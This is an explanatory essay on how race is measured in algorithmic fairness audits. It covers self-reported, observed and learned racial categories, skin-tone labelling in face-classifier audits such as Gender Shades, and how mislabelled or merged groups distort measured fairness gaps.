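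A label that depends on social position creates a circular problem for a fairness audit. In the youth survey, people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979 were more likely to identify as Hispanic in 2002 if they had been unemployed long-term or received welfare. When higher earners stop identifying with a category, its average income falls even if nobody earns less. A bank that compared loan approvals for customers who identify as Hispanic with approvals for everyone else could therefore overstate the gap between people of Hispanic origin and others.

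### Replacing race with learned categories

If racial categories are this unstable, researchers might do better to replace them. Hanna and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal to do this by Benthall, a computational social scientist, and Haynes, a scholar of race. Benthall and Haynes argued that systems that use racial categories reinforce them, while systems that ignore race reproduce racial inequality. They proposed using unsupervised learning, which finds groups in data without labels, to detect "race-like" categories in patterns of segregation. Such a program might, for example, group people by who lives near whom, and a fairness test would then compare those groups.

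The proposal appeals to anyone who thinks that institutions produce race. Governments, banks and landlords helped to create segregation, so a category derived from it reflects how institutions have treated people. Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem and like that the measure suits one particular inequality, but they reject the solution for several reasons.

One argument is that race exists as a social fact, whatever its origins, and that measuring something else sidesteps it. For example, a program that used only addresses would probably group a Black family in a mostly White suburb with its White neighbours, but a police officer who stopped the family's car would still see a Black driver. An audit of traffic stops that used the program's groups would miss the disparity it was meant to detect.

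Their second reason is that segregation is only one setting, and race works differently in criminal justice, schools and employment, so each needs its own measure. This is a good argument against using the learned categories everywhere, but not against using them for housing. By Hanna and colleagues' own reasoning, the categories could be one more dimension alongside Roth's.

Hanna and colleagues also expect people to treat any race-like category as race, as customers of DNA testing companies already do with their ancestry results. The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to the measures that Hanna and colleagues prefer, since readers can mistake observed race or a skin tone rating for race itself.

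Finally, they ask who does the classifying and for what purpose. They quote the writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who sees the real problem as the power to classify people and decide what follows. An algorithm that finds groups by itself does not remove that power, because someone still chooses the data, the number of groups and how the results are used.

### The recommendations in practice

Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to decide what they mean by race before measuring it, and to explain and justify their categories. They recommend collecting several measures where possible and studying how the choice of measure affects the results. They also want researchers to ask whether they need to compare by race at all, and to start from the problems that racially oppressed people identify. Some public health researchers do this by involving communities in their studies.

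Explaining the choice of a measure takes a few sentences, and the evidence from the youth survey suggests it is worth doing. Williams-Baron and Saperstein often found it hard to tell which of the four race measures a published paper had used. In advice that resembles that of Hanna and colleagues, they recommend that researchers start with how the inequality is likely to arise, choose a measure to match, and use statistical fit only as a secondary guide.

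Collecting several measures is harder because each one needs another question or another annotator. Some can't be collected at all, such as how the people in 200 million web images identify. More measures also reveal more about each person. If a file records both Ari's identity, "Filipino and Venezuelan", and an interviewer's label, "Hispanic", nobody else in it may have that combination, and anyone who knows Ari could find the row.

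The groups also shrink. If a system makes errors on about 10% of the people in a group of *n*, the margin of error on that figure is roughly

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*)

The margin of error is about one percentage point for 2,500 people but about 12 for 25 people, which is too wide to show whether the group is treated worse than others. Even with a sample of more than 12,000, Williams-Baron and Saperstein had to merge every category with fewer than 25 women or 25 men. Most test sets for software have fewer people in their smallest groups than a national survey does, so sometimes only a simple list of categories gives a usable answer.

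The advice to ask first whether race is needed works best when the data are visibly flawed. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and others of 13 American jurisdictions that used predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. In nine of them, the system used data from a period when the authorities were investigating the police for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A researcher doesn't need to compare error rates by race to see that such data are unsuitable. But it is hard to establish that policing was racially biased without recording people's race.

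Hanna and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the studies they cite mostly concern surveys and health, where the outcome is a person's income or illness rather than a program's mistakes. The survey evidence makes it likely that a fairness audit's results could also change with the dimension of race it uses, but it cannot show by how much.

Researchers have adopted this vocabulary unevenly. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, argues that although racial bias motivates much fairness research, the field remains mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism. Among those who do use the vocabulary, Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two facial emotion recognition programs on the FairFace photographs and, citing Hanna and colleagues, called the dataset's labels "observed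 race".

Khan and Stinson then examined a sample of the faces that the programs had classified as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Among those labelled White, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black and 37.7% of those labelled Southeast Asian. These labels are "observed race", so the figures describe people whom strangers placed in each group. Observed race is a reasonable choice here, since the programs also work only from the picture.

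But Khan and Stinson named the dimension after choosing the dataset, whereas Hanna and colleagues want researchers to choose the dimension first. Researchers can rarely do that with an existing face dataset. An auditor who wanted to know how the programs treat people who identify as Southeast Asian would have to find new participants and ask them how they identify.

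## Skin tone as a substitute for racial categories

Auditors working from photographs can avoid racial categories by sorting faces by a visible feature, usually skin tone. Hanna and colleagues list phenotype, which includes skin tone, as one dimension of race. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made sorting by skin tone well known in *Gender Shades*, where they tested how accurately commercial software recognised the gender of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

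### Why skin type instead of race

Buolamwini and Gebru objected to labeling pictures by race partly because people in one racial category can look very different. Americans who identify as Black, for example, have a wide range of skin tones, so a test on lighter-skinned Black people would not show how the software treats darker-skinned ones. They also objected that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They considered skin type "a more visually precise label", though they accepted race labels for other data, such as criminal records.

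Skin type may also affect a classifier's accuracy because default camera settings often suit lighter skin. Pictures of darker-skinned people may come out underexposed and lose detail that the classifier needs. This effect depends on how much light a person's skin reflects, regardless of their racial category.

Existing test sets could easily have hidden such a problem. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two of them by skin type and found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of those in the other had lighter skin. Only about 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

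### 1,270 parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations that were either mostly light-skinned or mostly dark-skinned. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. A dermatologist decided the final labels. Because a judgement from a photograph can easily be off by one type, the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker".

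In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
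| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru discuss these error rates as the share of each group that was misclassified, and only that reading fits the group sizes and the paper's other figures. However, the published paper defines the rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label.

The products were 88 to 94% accurate overall, but they misclassified darker-skinned women much more often than those figures suggest. The threshold between "male" and "female" may explain part of the pattern, especially for Face++, which misclassified many women and hardly any men. It can't explain the whole gap between skin types, because all three products made far more errors on darker faces even when women and men were counted together.

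Differences between the photographs might have caused the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of good quality and 91 of the 437 politicians had lighter skin. The pattern was the same, with Microsoft's classifier misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. However, the comparison between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women is somewhat weak, because only about 27 of the lighter-skinned politicians were women.

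The study replaced racial categories with skin tone but kept the usual gender labels. Annotators marked each politician "female" or "male" based on name, title and appearance in the photograph, so the label mostly records perceived gender. Buolamwini and Gebru used two categories because the products did, and wrote that this "reductionist view of gender" does not address transgender identities. They also noted that no company had documented whether its software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. Hanna and colleagues praise the study's treatment of race but note that it did not treat gender similarly. The benchmark therefore could not reveal the errors on trans people that Scheuerman and colleagues measured a year later.

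### Later audits

The figures in the table are for products from 2017. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which uses skin tone to audit image generators from Google and OpenAI, describes a follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini that found much smaller gaps. By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

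*Saving Face* (2020) also found that Clarifai, whose gender classifier nobody had publicly audited before, had larger gaps in error rates between groups than Amazon and Microsoft, which had already updated their products in response to audits. This suggests that companies improved mainly when someone published their error rates, though three companies are too few to be sure.

A company can also improve its score on a known test without improving its product as much. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran newer software on the same parliamentarians' portraits. Microsoft's software misclassified 4.1% of the darker-skinned women and 6.6% of the darker-skinned men, who now had its highest error rate. Amazon's misclassified 3.3% of the darker-skinned women. Qiu and colleagues warn that the companies may in effect have trained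 their software on these portraits, which had become famous. A classifier that the researchers trained without the portraits still misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on a collection of police mugshots, which has race labels instead of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 3.7% of the Black women and 1.0% of the White women, while Amazon's misclassified 7.1% of the Black women and 2.1% of the White women. Black women had the highest error rate with every classifier, including the researchers' own. So by 2021 the leading products had become much more accurate, but a smaller gap remained.

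### Is skin tone the cause?

A higher error rate for darker-skinned people does not prove that skin tone causes the errors. About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians in the benchmark were African and 87% of the lighter-skinned ones were European, so the two groups could also differ in face shape, hairstyle and make-up. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

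In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested how skin tone affects gender classification by changing the skin and leaving the rest of the face alone. They worked at IBM, which Buolamwini and Gebru had audited. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and lightened or darkened the skin by two methods. IBM's classifier gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin of darker-skinned women changed most scores by no more than 0.1. Depending on the method, only five or nine of the 212 women were misclassified before lightening and correctly classified after it. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

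That conclusion is slightly too strong. The classifier originally misclassified only about 35 of these women, so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of its errors, though most remained.

Of the 33 darker-skinned women who were misclassified, 29 had short hair, which made hair seem a better explanation. But when the researchers cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers, accuracy was still lowest for darker-skinned women. An analysis of another classifier suggested that its results depended on the lips, eyes and cheeks, and on make-up, which made a female label much more likely.

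In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) used an image generator to alter skin colour in 30,000 celebrity photographs. Lighter skin made classifiers more likely to label a face female. The accuracy of Amazon's classifier on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7% when the researchers lightened the skin and rose to 97.7% when they darkened it. Darker skin lowered accuracy on women by at most 2.3 percentage points in the four classifiers they tested. These estimates are rough because the generator sometimes also changed the background or the person's gaze. But they agree with the IBM study that skin tone has some effect, though one much smaller than the accuracy gaps of 19 to 29 points between darker- and lighter-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

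Facial expression can affect gender classification far more than skin tone does. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on computer-generated faces, grouped by race instead of skin tone. On pictures from one generator, the classifier DeepFace classified 68.7% of the "happy" women as female but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones.

None of this contradicts the original audit's finding about whom the products failed, but it does affect the remedy, because better-exposed photographs would probably have helped less than training on a wider range of faces. It also means that "darker" in this benchmark was close to a label for African politicians, so the study's skin-tone categories were more closely tied to race than their labels suggest.

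### From sunburn to colour swatches

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The first version had four types, all for White people, and a later one added types for brown and darker skin.

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, which a portrait does not show. Annotators who label photographs by Fitzpatrick type are therefore using the scale as a colour chart, which weakens its validity as a measure of skin type. The scale is also uneven, since three of its six types can apply to people usually seen as White, leaving three for most of the world. Buolamwini and Gebru called these categories "fairly coarse" but considered the scale a scientifically based place to start. Merging the six types into two groups is coarser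 still, because it separates the neighbouring types III and IV but treats types IV and VI as the same.

People also turn Fitzpatrick skin types back into racial categories. According to Thong and colleagues, up to half of dermatologists use the scale to describe race or ethnicity.

In 2022 Google released an alternative, the Monk Skin Tone scale. Google designed its ten colour swatches to represent a broader range of people, working with Ellis Monk, a sociologist who studies how Americans treat people with lighter and darker skin. Annotators match skin to a swatch, so the label at least describes something visible.

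### How annotators and procedures change the label

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared the Monk and Fitzpatrick skin tone scales in an experiment with 165 annotators in the United States. The researchers knew of no previous public evaluation of the Monk scale. Each annotator saw six pictures and, for each one, marked the lightest and darkest plausible skin tones on a continuous slider. The distance between the two marks measured that annotator's uncertainty, and the spread of marks across annotators measured disagreement. The researchers varied which scale's swatches appeared below the slider, whether the swatches ran from light to dark or dark to light, and whether the picture was a portrait or a medical photograph of a skin condition.

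The two scales gave broadly similar results, and annotator agreement did not differ significantly between them. Annotators agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin. They generally gave narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the swatches started at the dark end, though not when they judged skin patches on the Fitzpatrick scale. Annotators always set the lower end of their range first, which may explain part of this effect.

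Annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their answers. But 78% of them were White and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The researchers also had no correct answer for each picture, so they could test reliability but not validity.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators may have agreed more about portraits because they could also see the person's apparent race. If so, some of the consistency of skin tone labels comes from the racial categories that those labels are supposed to replace.

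Most published papers give readers little information with which to check for such problems. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure in detail, analysed the uncertainty in the labels and reported how many people had each skin tone. Four of the 50 used racial terms as skin tones. One had a category called "Asian-skin", and another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

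### Calculating colour from a picture

Software can calculate a skin tone directly from the picture, with no annotator. The usual method describes each pixel in CIELAB, a colour system meant to match human perception. It has three values: *L*\* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), *a*\* from green to red, and *b*\* from blue to yellow. The most common skin measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

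ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π

A larger individual typology angle means lighter skin, and researchers often treat anything above 28° as light. Like Fitzpatrick's scale, the formula originally described how White people's skin tans. It leaves out redness (*a*\*).

Thong and colleagues propose measuring lightness by *L*\* alone and adding a second measure, the hue angle:

*h*\* = arctan(*b*\* / *a*\*) × 180/π

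A low hue angle means redder skin and a high hue angle means yellower skin. Suppose two faces both have *L*\* = 65 and *b*\* = 16, but *a*\* is 12 for one and 9 for the other. Both have an ITA of about 43°, so an audit based on ITA would treat them as identical. Their hue angles are about 53° and 61°, which puts them on opposite sides of the 55° line that Thong and colleagues draw between red and yellow.

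One program scores the skin color of a face by finding the skin pixels, sorting them into five clusters and averaging the three lightest, which leaves out shadows and facial hair. In two popular face datasets, only 6.3% and 4.7% of the pictures showed skin that was both dark and yellow.

Measuring skin hue, from red to yellow, also revealed differences that lightness alone would miss. Thong and colleagues made 22,500 pairs of faces and gave each pair to Twitter's picture-cropping algorithm, which had to keep one face. It kept the face with lighter skin over the one with darker skin about 61% of the time, and the face with redder skin over the one with yellower skin about 58% of the time. In another test, making skin redder caused Microsoft's system to label more unsmiling people as smiling, which reduced its accuracy on unsmiling people from 80.8% to 69.8%.

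A calculated value is more consistent than a person's judgement, but it depends on the photograph as much as on the skin. When Thong and colleagues changed the direction and strength of the light on a face, hue stayed stable but *L*\* moved by up to six points, enough to move many faces across their threshold of 60 between light and dark. They accept the variation in *L*\* because they want to measure apparent skin colour, the colour in the picture, which is all that the software receives.

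Measuring skin directly requires the person to be present, so it can't be done for faces collected from the web. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) used a handheld colour sensor pressed against volunteers' hands and cheeks. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) also treats skin tone as a continuous colour value, but derives it from pictures of faces with a proprietary model, which makes it harder for others to check.

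### The argument over substitution

The case for skin tone is strongest when the system being tested uses only images. Barrett and colleagues point out that such a system has no access to the social aspects of race, so racial groups are a poor match for what it processes. Hanna and colleagues partly agree. They credit Buolamwini and her co-authors with moving computer vision audits from racial categories towards phenotype, and note that for a vision system, race as observed from appearance is more or less the same as phenotype. Skin tone is also more practical to use, since privacy law protects data on race and ethnicity, and many image collections don't include such data.

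But Hanna and colleagues also insist that researchers must not equate race with phenotype. A skin tone label could not reveal discrimination based on a name or an accent, such as a recruiter's reaction to the surname Mendoza. Even where only appearance matters, skin tone captures just part of it. Thong and colleagues analysed 739 studio portraits and found that skin lightness separated people who identified as Black from those who identified as White, but Latino and White people had similar lightness. They warn that a team that tracked only lightness could cover the whole range with Black and White faces and leave out Indian and Asian people.

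They recommend hue partly because it distinguishes some of these groups. Using hue is a sensible way to make a dataset more varied, but it infers ethnicity from skin colour, and a yellow hue does not define "Asian" any more than dark skin defines "Black".

Another objection is that phenotype labels could be misused. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset labels the dimensions and proportions of people's faces, and Hanna and colleagues fear that researchers will use such measurements to predict people's inner traits. They see a risk of repeating physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features, which helped to promote scientific racism.

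Measuring faces to test software is different from measuring them to judge people, and recording a single value for skin tone seems far from the latter. But the risk is hard to avoid entirely. The IBM experiments suggest that face shape explains more of the gender errors than skin tone does, so an auditor looking for the cause would need the kind of measurements that worry Hanna and colleagues. One precaution would be to use these measurements only for testing and not release them with people's pictures.

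### A dataset that returned to ethnicity

Some researchers have considered skin tone and rejected it. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 images from WIDER-FACE, a standard test for software that locates faces in pictures. An earlier team had already labelled many of the same faces by skin tone, but Moussi and colleagues chose to label perceived ethnicity as Asian, Black, Indian or White.

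They argue that lighting varies so much in these pictures that ethnicity is easier to judge than skin tone. Their example is two photographs of Barack Obama, whose skin looks noticeably darker in one than in the other. They also point out that European Union law prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone.

Most annotators recognise Obama and already know how he identifies, which makes the example less convincing. They would have to guess how a stranger identifies. The change in skin tone between the two photographs is also a problem only if the label is meant to describe the person. If the label is meant to test whether software fails to find faces that look dark in the picture, the two photographs should have different labels.

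The legal argument for using racial categories instead of skin tone is better. A company that has to show it does not discriminate by ethnic origin needs groups that at least resemble ethnic groups, and a "darker" category would put many Indian and Black people in the same group.

The researchers had one person label every face, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have disagreed. They removed the whole picture whenever a face was unclear or fitted none of the four categories. To check the remaining labels, they showed that a face recognition model tended to score faces with the same label as similar, which is evidence that the labels are consistent but not that they match how the people would identify. Using these labels, they found that a face detector missed Black people's faces more often than other people's. Leaving Black people out of the training data also increased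 the differences between groups more than leaving out any other group did. Earlier studies of face detection that used skin tone likewise found lower accuracy for darker-skinned people, so in this case the choice of label did not change the main conclusion.

### Questions that skin tone can answer

Skin tone is the best choice when the suspected problem is optical. Some heart rate monitors shine light into the skin and can give wrong readings on darker skin, and software that diagnoses skin lesions can make more mistakes on it. A race label would be a poor substitute because people in one racial category may have very different skin tones. The relevant measure for a medical device is the colour of the skin itself, while for a camera or face detector it is the apparent colour in the picture.

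Skin tone is also useful for studying colourism, the worse treatment of people with darker skin, including within one racial group. Barrett and colleagues cite Monk's work linking skin tone to sentencing in American courts. A researcher needs to record both race and skin tone to find out whether darker-skinned Black defendants receive longer sentences than lighter-skinned ones.

Equal error rates across skin tones do not show that a system treats racial groups equally. A face recognition product could have the same error rate for lighter and darker faces but make many more mistakes on East Asian people, most of whom could be in the lighter group. For a study of lending or hiring in the United States, even a crude list of races would probably be better than skin tone, which was the weakest predictor of inequality in Howell and Emerson's comparison.

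## How the choice of categories changes a fairness result

The same system can pass or fail a fairness test depending on how many groups the tester uses and who assigned people to them. The usual formulas don't show this because they take each person's group label as given.

### Four criteria that share one variable

Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the software approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 that the applicant would repay, and *A* the applicant's group, either 0 or 1. A group fairness criterion is a rule that some statistic of the decisions must be equal across groups. The simplest, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

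P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank could satisfy this rule by choosing reliable borrowers from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. If the groups repay at different rates, the rule would also forbid perfectly accurate decisions. Under their alternative, equal opportunity, the software must approve the same share of each group's reliable borrowers:

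P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, so the equation has to hold for both values of *y*:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Calibration applies to software that gives each applicant a score, *R*, instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to:

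P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = 1), for every score *r*

Fairness criteria such as equal error rates and calibration can conflict. Carey and Wu recount that COMPAS, which failed ProPublica's comparison of false positives, passed other researchers' tests for calibration. A system that makes mistakes can meet both criteria only if the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who reoffend or repay. Base rates depend on who counts as a member of each group, so redrawing the groups can create or remove the conflict.

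Every formula uses *A*, but none includes a term for how group membership was determined. Hardt and colleagues state that they assume data on group membership is available. They also ignore sampling error because, they argue, with two reasonably balanced groups, researchers need only eight numbers to describe all the relevant statistics and can estimate them very accurately. Newer work often starts from similar assumptions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) allows any number of groups, but no one can belong to more than one. It gives the example "when A represents gender, k = 2", where *k* is the number of groups.

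### When some labels are wrong

Suppose the bank rejects 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, and that every applicant is either Black or White but some are mislabelled. Let *p* be the share of applicants labelled Black who are Black, and *q* the share of applicants labelled White who are White. Assume also that the bank rejects mislabelled Black applicants as often as correctly labelled ones, and likewise for White applicants.

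Each labelled group is then a mixture. If *b* and *w* are the true rejection rates for Black and White applicants, the measured rates are:

labelled Black: *pb* + (1 − *p*)*w*

labelled White: (1 − *q*)*b* + *qw*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (*p* + *q* − 1)(*b* − *w*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the measured rates are 29% and 22%. The true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

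Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this rule in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* and show how to correct for inaccurate labels. For example, a bank that wants to keep the true gap below 5 points must keep the measured gap below 3.5. If *p* + *q* = 1, the labels contain no information about the groups and the measured gap is always zero. If the sum is less than 1, the measured gap runs in the opposite direction to the true gap. The same rule works for equal opportunity, but *p* and *q* must then be calculated only for the people who would repay, because the labels may be more or less accurate for them.

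When a group is small, its measured gap can be much smaller than the true gap even if nearly all the labels are right. Suppose 10% of applicants are Black and 95% of the people in each group are labelled correctly. Among 1,000 applicants, 95 of the 100 Black applicants are labelled Black, but so are 45 of the 900 White applicants. The share of people labelled Black who are Black (*p*) is therefore 95 out of 140, or about 0.68. The share of people labelled White who are White (*q*) is about 0.99. With these values, a true gap of 10 points is measured as about 6.7.

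The gap can also grow, because labelling errors often depend on the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. Of the advantaged group, 70 live in a rich neighbourhood and 30 in a poor one, and for the disadvantaged group the numbers are reversed. A bank approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. An auditor who does not know anyone's race labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. The measured rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40. If the errors had been unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap would have been 16 points.

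In another of their examples, the bank favours the disadvantaged group at each income level. It approves 80% of that group's rich applicants and 30% of its poor applicants, compared with 70% and 20% for the advantaged group. Because more of the disadvantaged group are poor, its overall approval rate is still lower, at 45% compared with 55%. The auditor measures these overall rates as 27% and 73%, a gap of 46 percentage points instead of 10.

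Real data can contain both kinds of distortion. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared the self-reported race of voters in North Carolina with race inferred from their names and addresses, and related each to car insurance prices. With several groups, the result for each inferred label is a weighted mixture of the true results for all the groups, which pulls estimates towards the majority group. But the errors in inferred race also varied with a neighbourhood's wealth and racial make-up, and were still correlated with insurance prices after the researchers allowed for other factors. The estimated disparities could therefore be too small or too large.

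A gap can reverse even when few labels are wrong. Suppose the bank rejects 300 of its 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of its 1,000 White applicants. It asks about race only after making its decisions, and 100 of the rejected Black applicants say they are White because they fear further discrimination. The bank's records now show 200 rejections among 900 Black applicants (22.2%) and 300 among 1,100 White applicants (27.3%). Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but White applicants appear worse off.

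If the bank then adjusted its software to remove the apparent gap, it would widen the true one. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) examines what fairness on unreliable labels guarantees for the true groups, and notes that image collections often lack labels, so researchers may estimate them with a classifier. Under the rule above, equal measured rates imply equal true rates as long as the errors are unrelated to the outcome and *p* + *q* does not equal 1.

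Death certificates provide a real example of labels that depend on the outcome. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* (Noymer, Penner and Saperstein, 2011) compared about 22,800 American certificates from 1993 with later survey answers from someone close to the dead person, usually a relative. The two sources disagreed about race in only 1.1% of cases, but the disagreements followed stereotypes. Among people whose race was the same according to the survey, the odds of being listed as American Indian on the certificate were 2.9 times as high for those who had died of cirrhosis, a liver disease often associated with alcohol. The odds of being listed as Black were 2.4 times as high for homicide victims, and 4.4 times as high after adjusting for income, occupation and other factors.

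Disagreements between relatives and death certificates about race had little effect on the national homicide figures. Of the 12,937 homicide victims recorded as Black, relatives would have described 204 (1.6%) differently. This can explain very little of the difference in official homicide rates, which were 6.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. The figures for American Indians are less reliable, because relatives disagreed with 8.8% of the certificates that gave that race.

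### When a category hides a smaller group

A label can be correct for everyone and still hide a disparity. Suppose a face recognition program makes errors on 5% of 900 East Asian people and 25% of 100 South Asian people. If the test set has only one label for both, "Asian", the program's error rate is:

(900 × 5% + 100 × 25%) / 1,000 = (45 + 25) / 1,000 = 7%

If the error rate for White people is also 7%, the report will show no gap between Asian and White people, although the program fails South Asian people five times as often as East Asian people. Readers could not detect this difference from the published figures.

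Small groups are the most likely to disappear from the results in this way. *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity* reports that administrative data often include American Indians and Alaska Natives under "other" because their numbers are small. US death certificates also get their race wrong more often than any other group's. *The Contributions of Selected Diseases to Disparities in Death Rates* cites research that found these errors to be a minimal concern in death rates for Black and White people but potentially a substantial one for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

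Testing race and gender separately also merges subgroups whose error rates may differ. Suppose a program makes errors on 20% of Black women, 10% of Black men, 10% of White women and 20% of White men, with equal numbers in each group. The error rate is 15% for Black people, White people, women and men, so the program passes both tests. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes how a model can look acceptable on every attribute in a report while harming a subgroup. It adds that missing labels may also change which remedy an audit recommends, and that readers need to know how much the recommendation would vary even if no labels were missing.

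*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* measures a system's unfairness by the largest gap in rates between any two groups. Splitting a broad group into smaller ones can never reduce this gap and will usually increase it, because the broad group's rate is an average of the rates for its parts. A system tested on seven races will therefore tend to look less fair than the same system tested on two.

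### When the label measures something else

Race has several dimensions, and a label that is correct for one may be a poor guide to another. The calculation for wrong labels left this out by assuming that each person has one true group. Suppose software that looks for shoplifters on video flags 30% of people who look Hispanic and 20% of everyone else. An auditor groups the same people by whether they tick "Hispanic" on a form. Suppose 60% of those who tick it look Hispanic on video, and 95% of those who don't tick it don't look Hispanic. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95, the auditor measures a gap of 5.5 points instead of 10, even though everyone answered the form truthfully.

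When people are grouped by the race they report, someone who ticks "Hispanic" but whom strangers take to be Asian dilutes the measured gap between groups. Observed race, which is based on appearance, would be the better label for measuring that gap.

Courts may not accept racial labels based on appearance. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a case in which the US Department of Justice accused a sheriff in North Carolina of targeting Latinos. The department's expert needed to know how often Hispanic drivers broke traffic laws, so he had two observers sit in parked cars and record which offending drivers looked Hispanic, as an officer would also have had to judge. The judge excluded the study because it had no standard for who looked Hispanic and relied on the observers' "subjective views", and in 2015 he ruled against the government.

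The judge's objection is partly about reliability. An auditor could address that part by having several observers classify the same drivers and reporting how often they agree. But agreement would not make the label objective, because an officer's perception is subjective and any valid measure of it will be too.

### Treating groups as interchangeable

Better labels would not satisfy Hanna and colleagues, who object to the fairness equations themselves because swapping *A* = 0 and *A* = 1 changes nothing. A shortfall of 10 points for White applicants violates demographic parity exactly as much as a shortfall of 10 points for Black applicants, although only the second adds to a long history of exclusion. In their view, group fairness tries to equalize results across groups without regard for how the groups differ, and so treats people alike in the algorithm even though society does not.

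They draw on Black feminist writers, including the geographer Katherine McKittrick, who argue that treating oppressed groups as equivalent hides what is distinctive about the oppression of Black women. A simple statistical example is the program that passed both tests despite making errors on 20% of Black women. But the objection would still apply if a tester gave Black women their own row, because the formula would treat that row like any other.

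Some fairness measures distinguish between the groups being compared. Under the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, a selection process raises concern if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Hardt and colleagues note that researchers have formalised this as a one-sided rule, which a system breaks only by favouring one particular group. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* keeps the plus or minus sign on each gap so that readers can see which group is worse off. These measures show who is disadvantaged, but not why it matters or what anyone should do about it.

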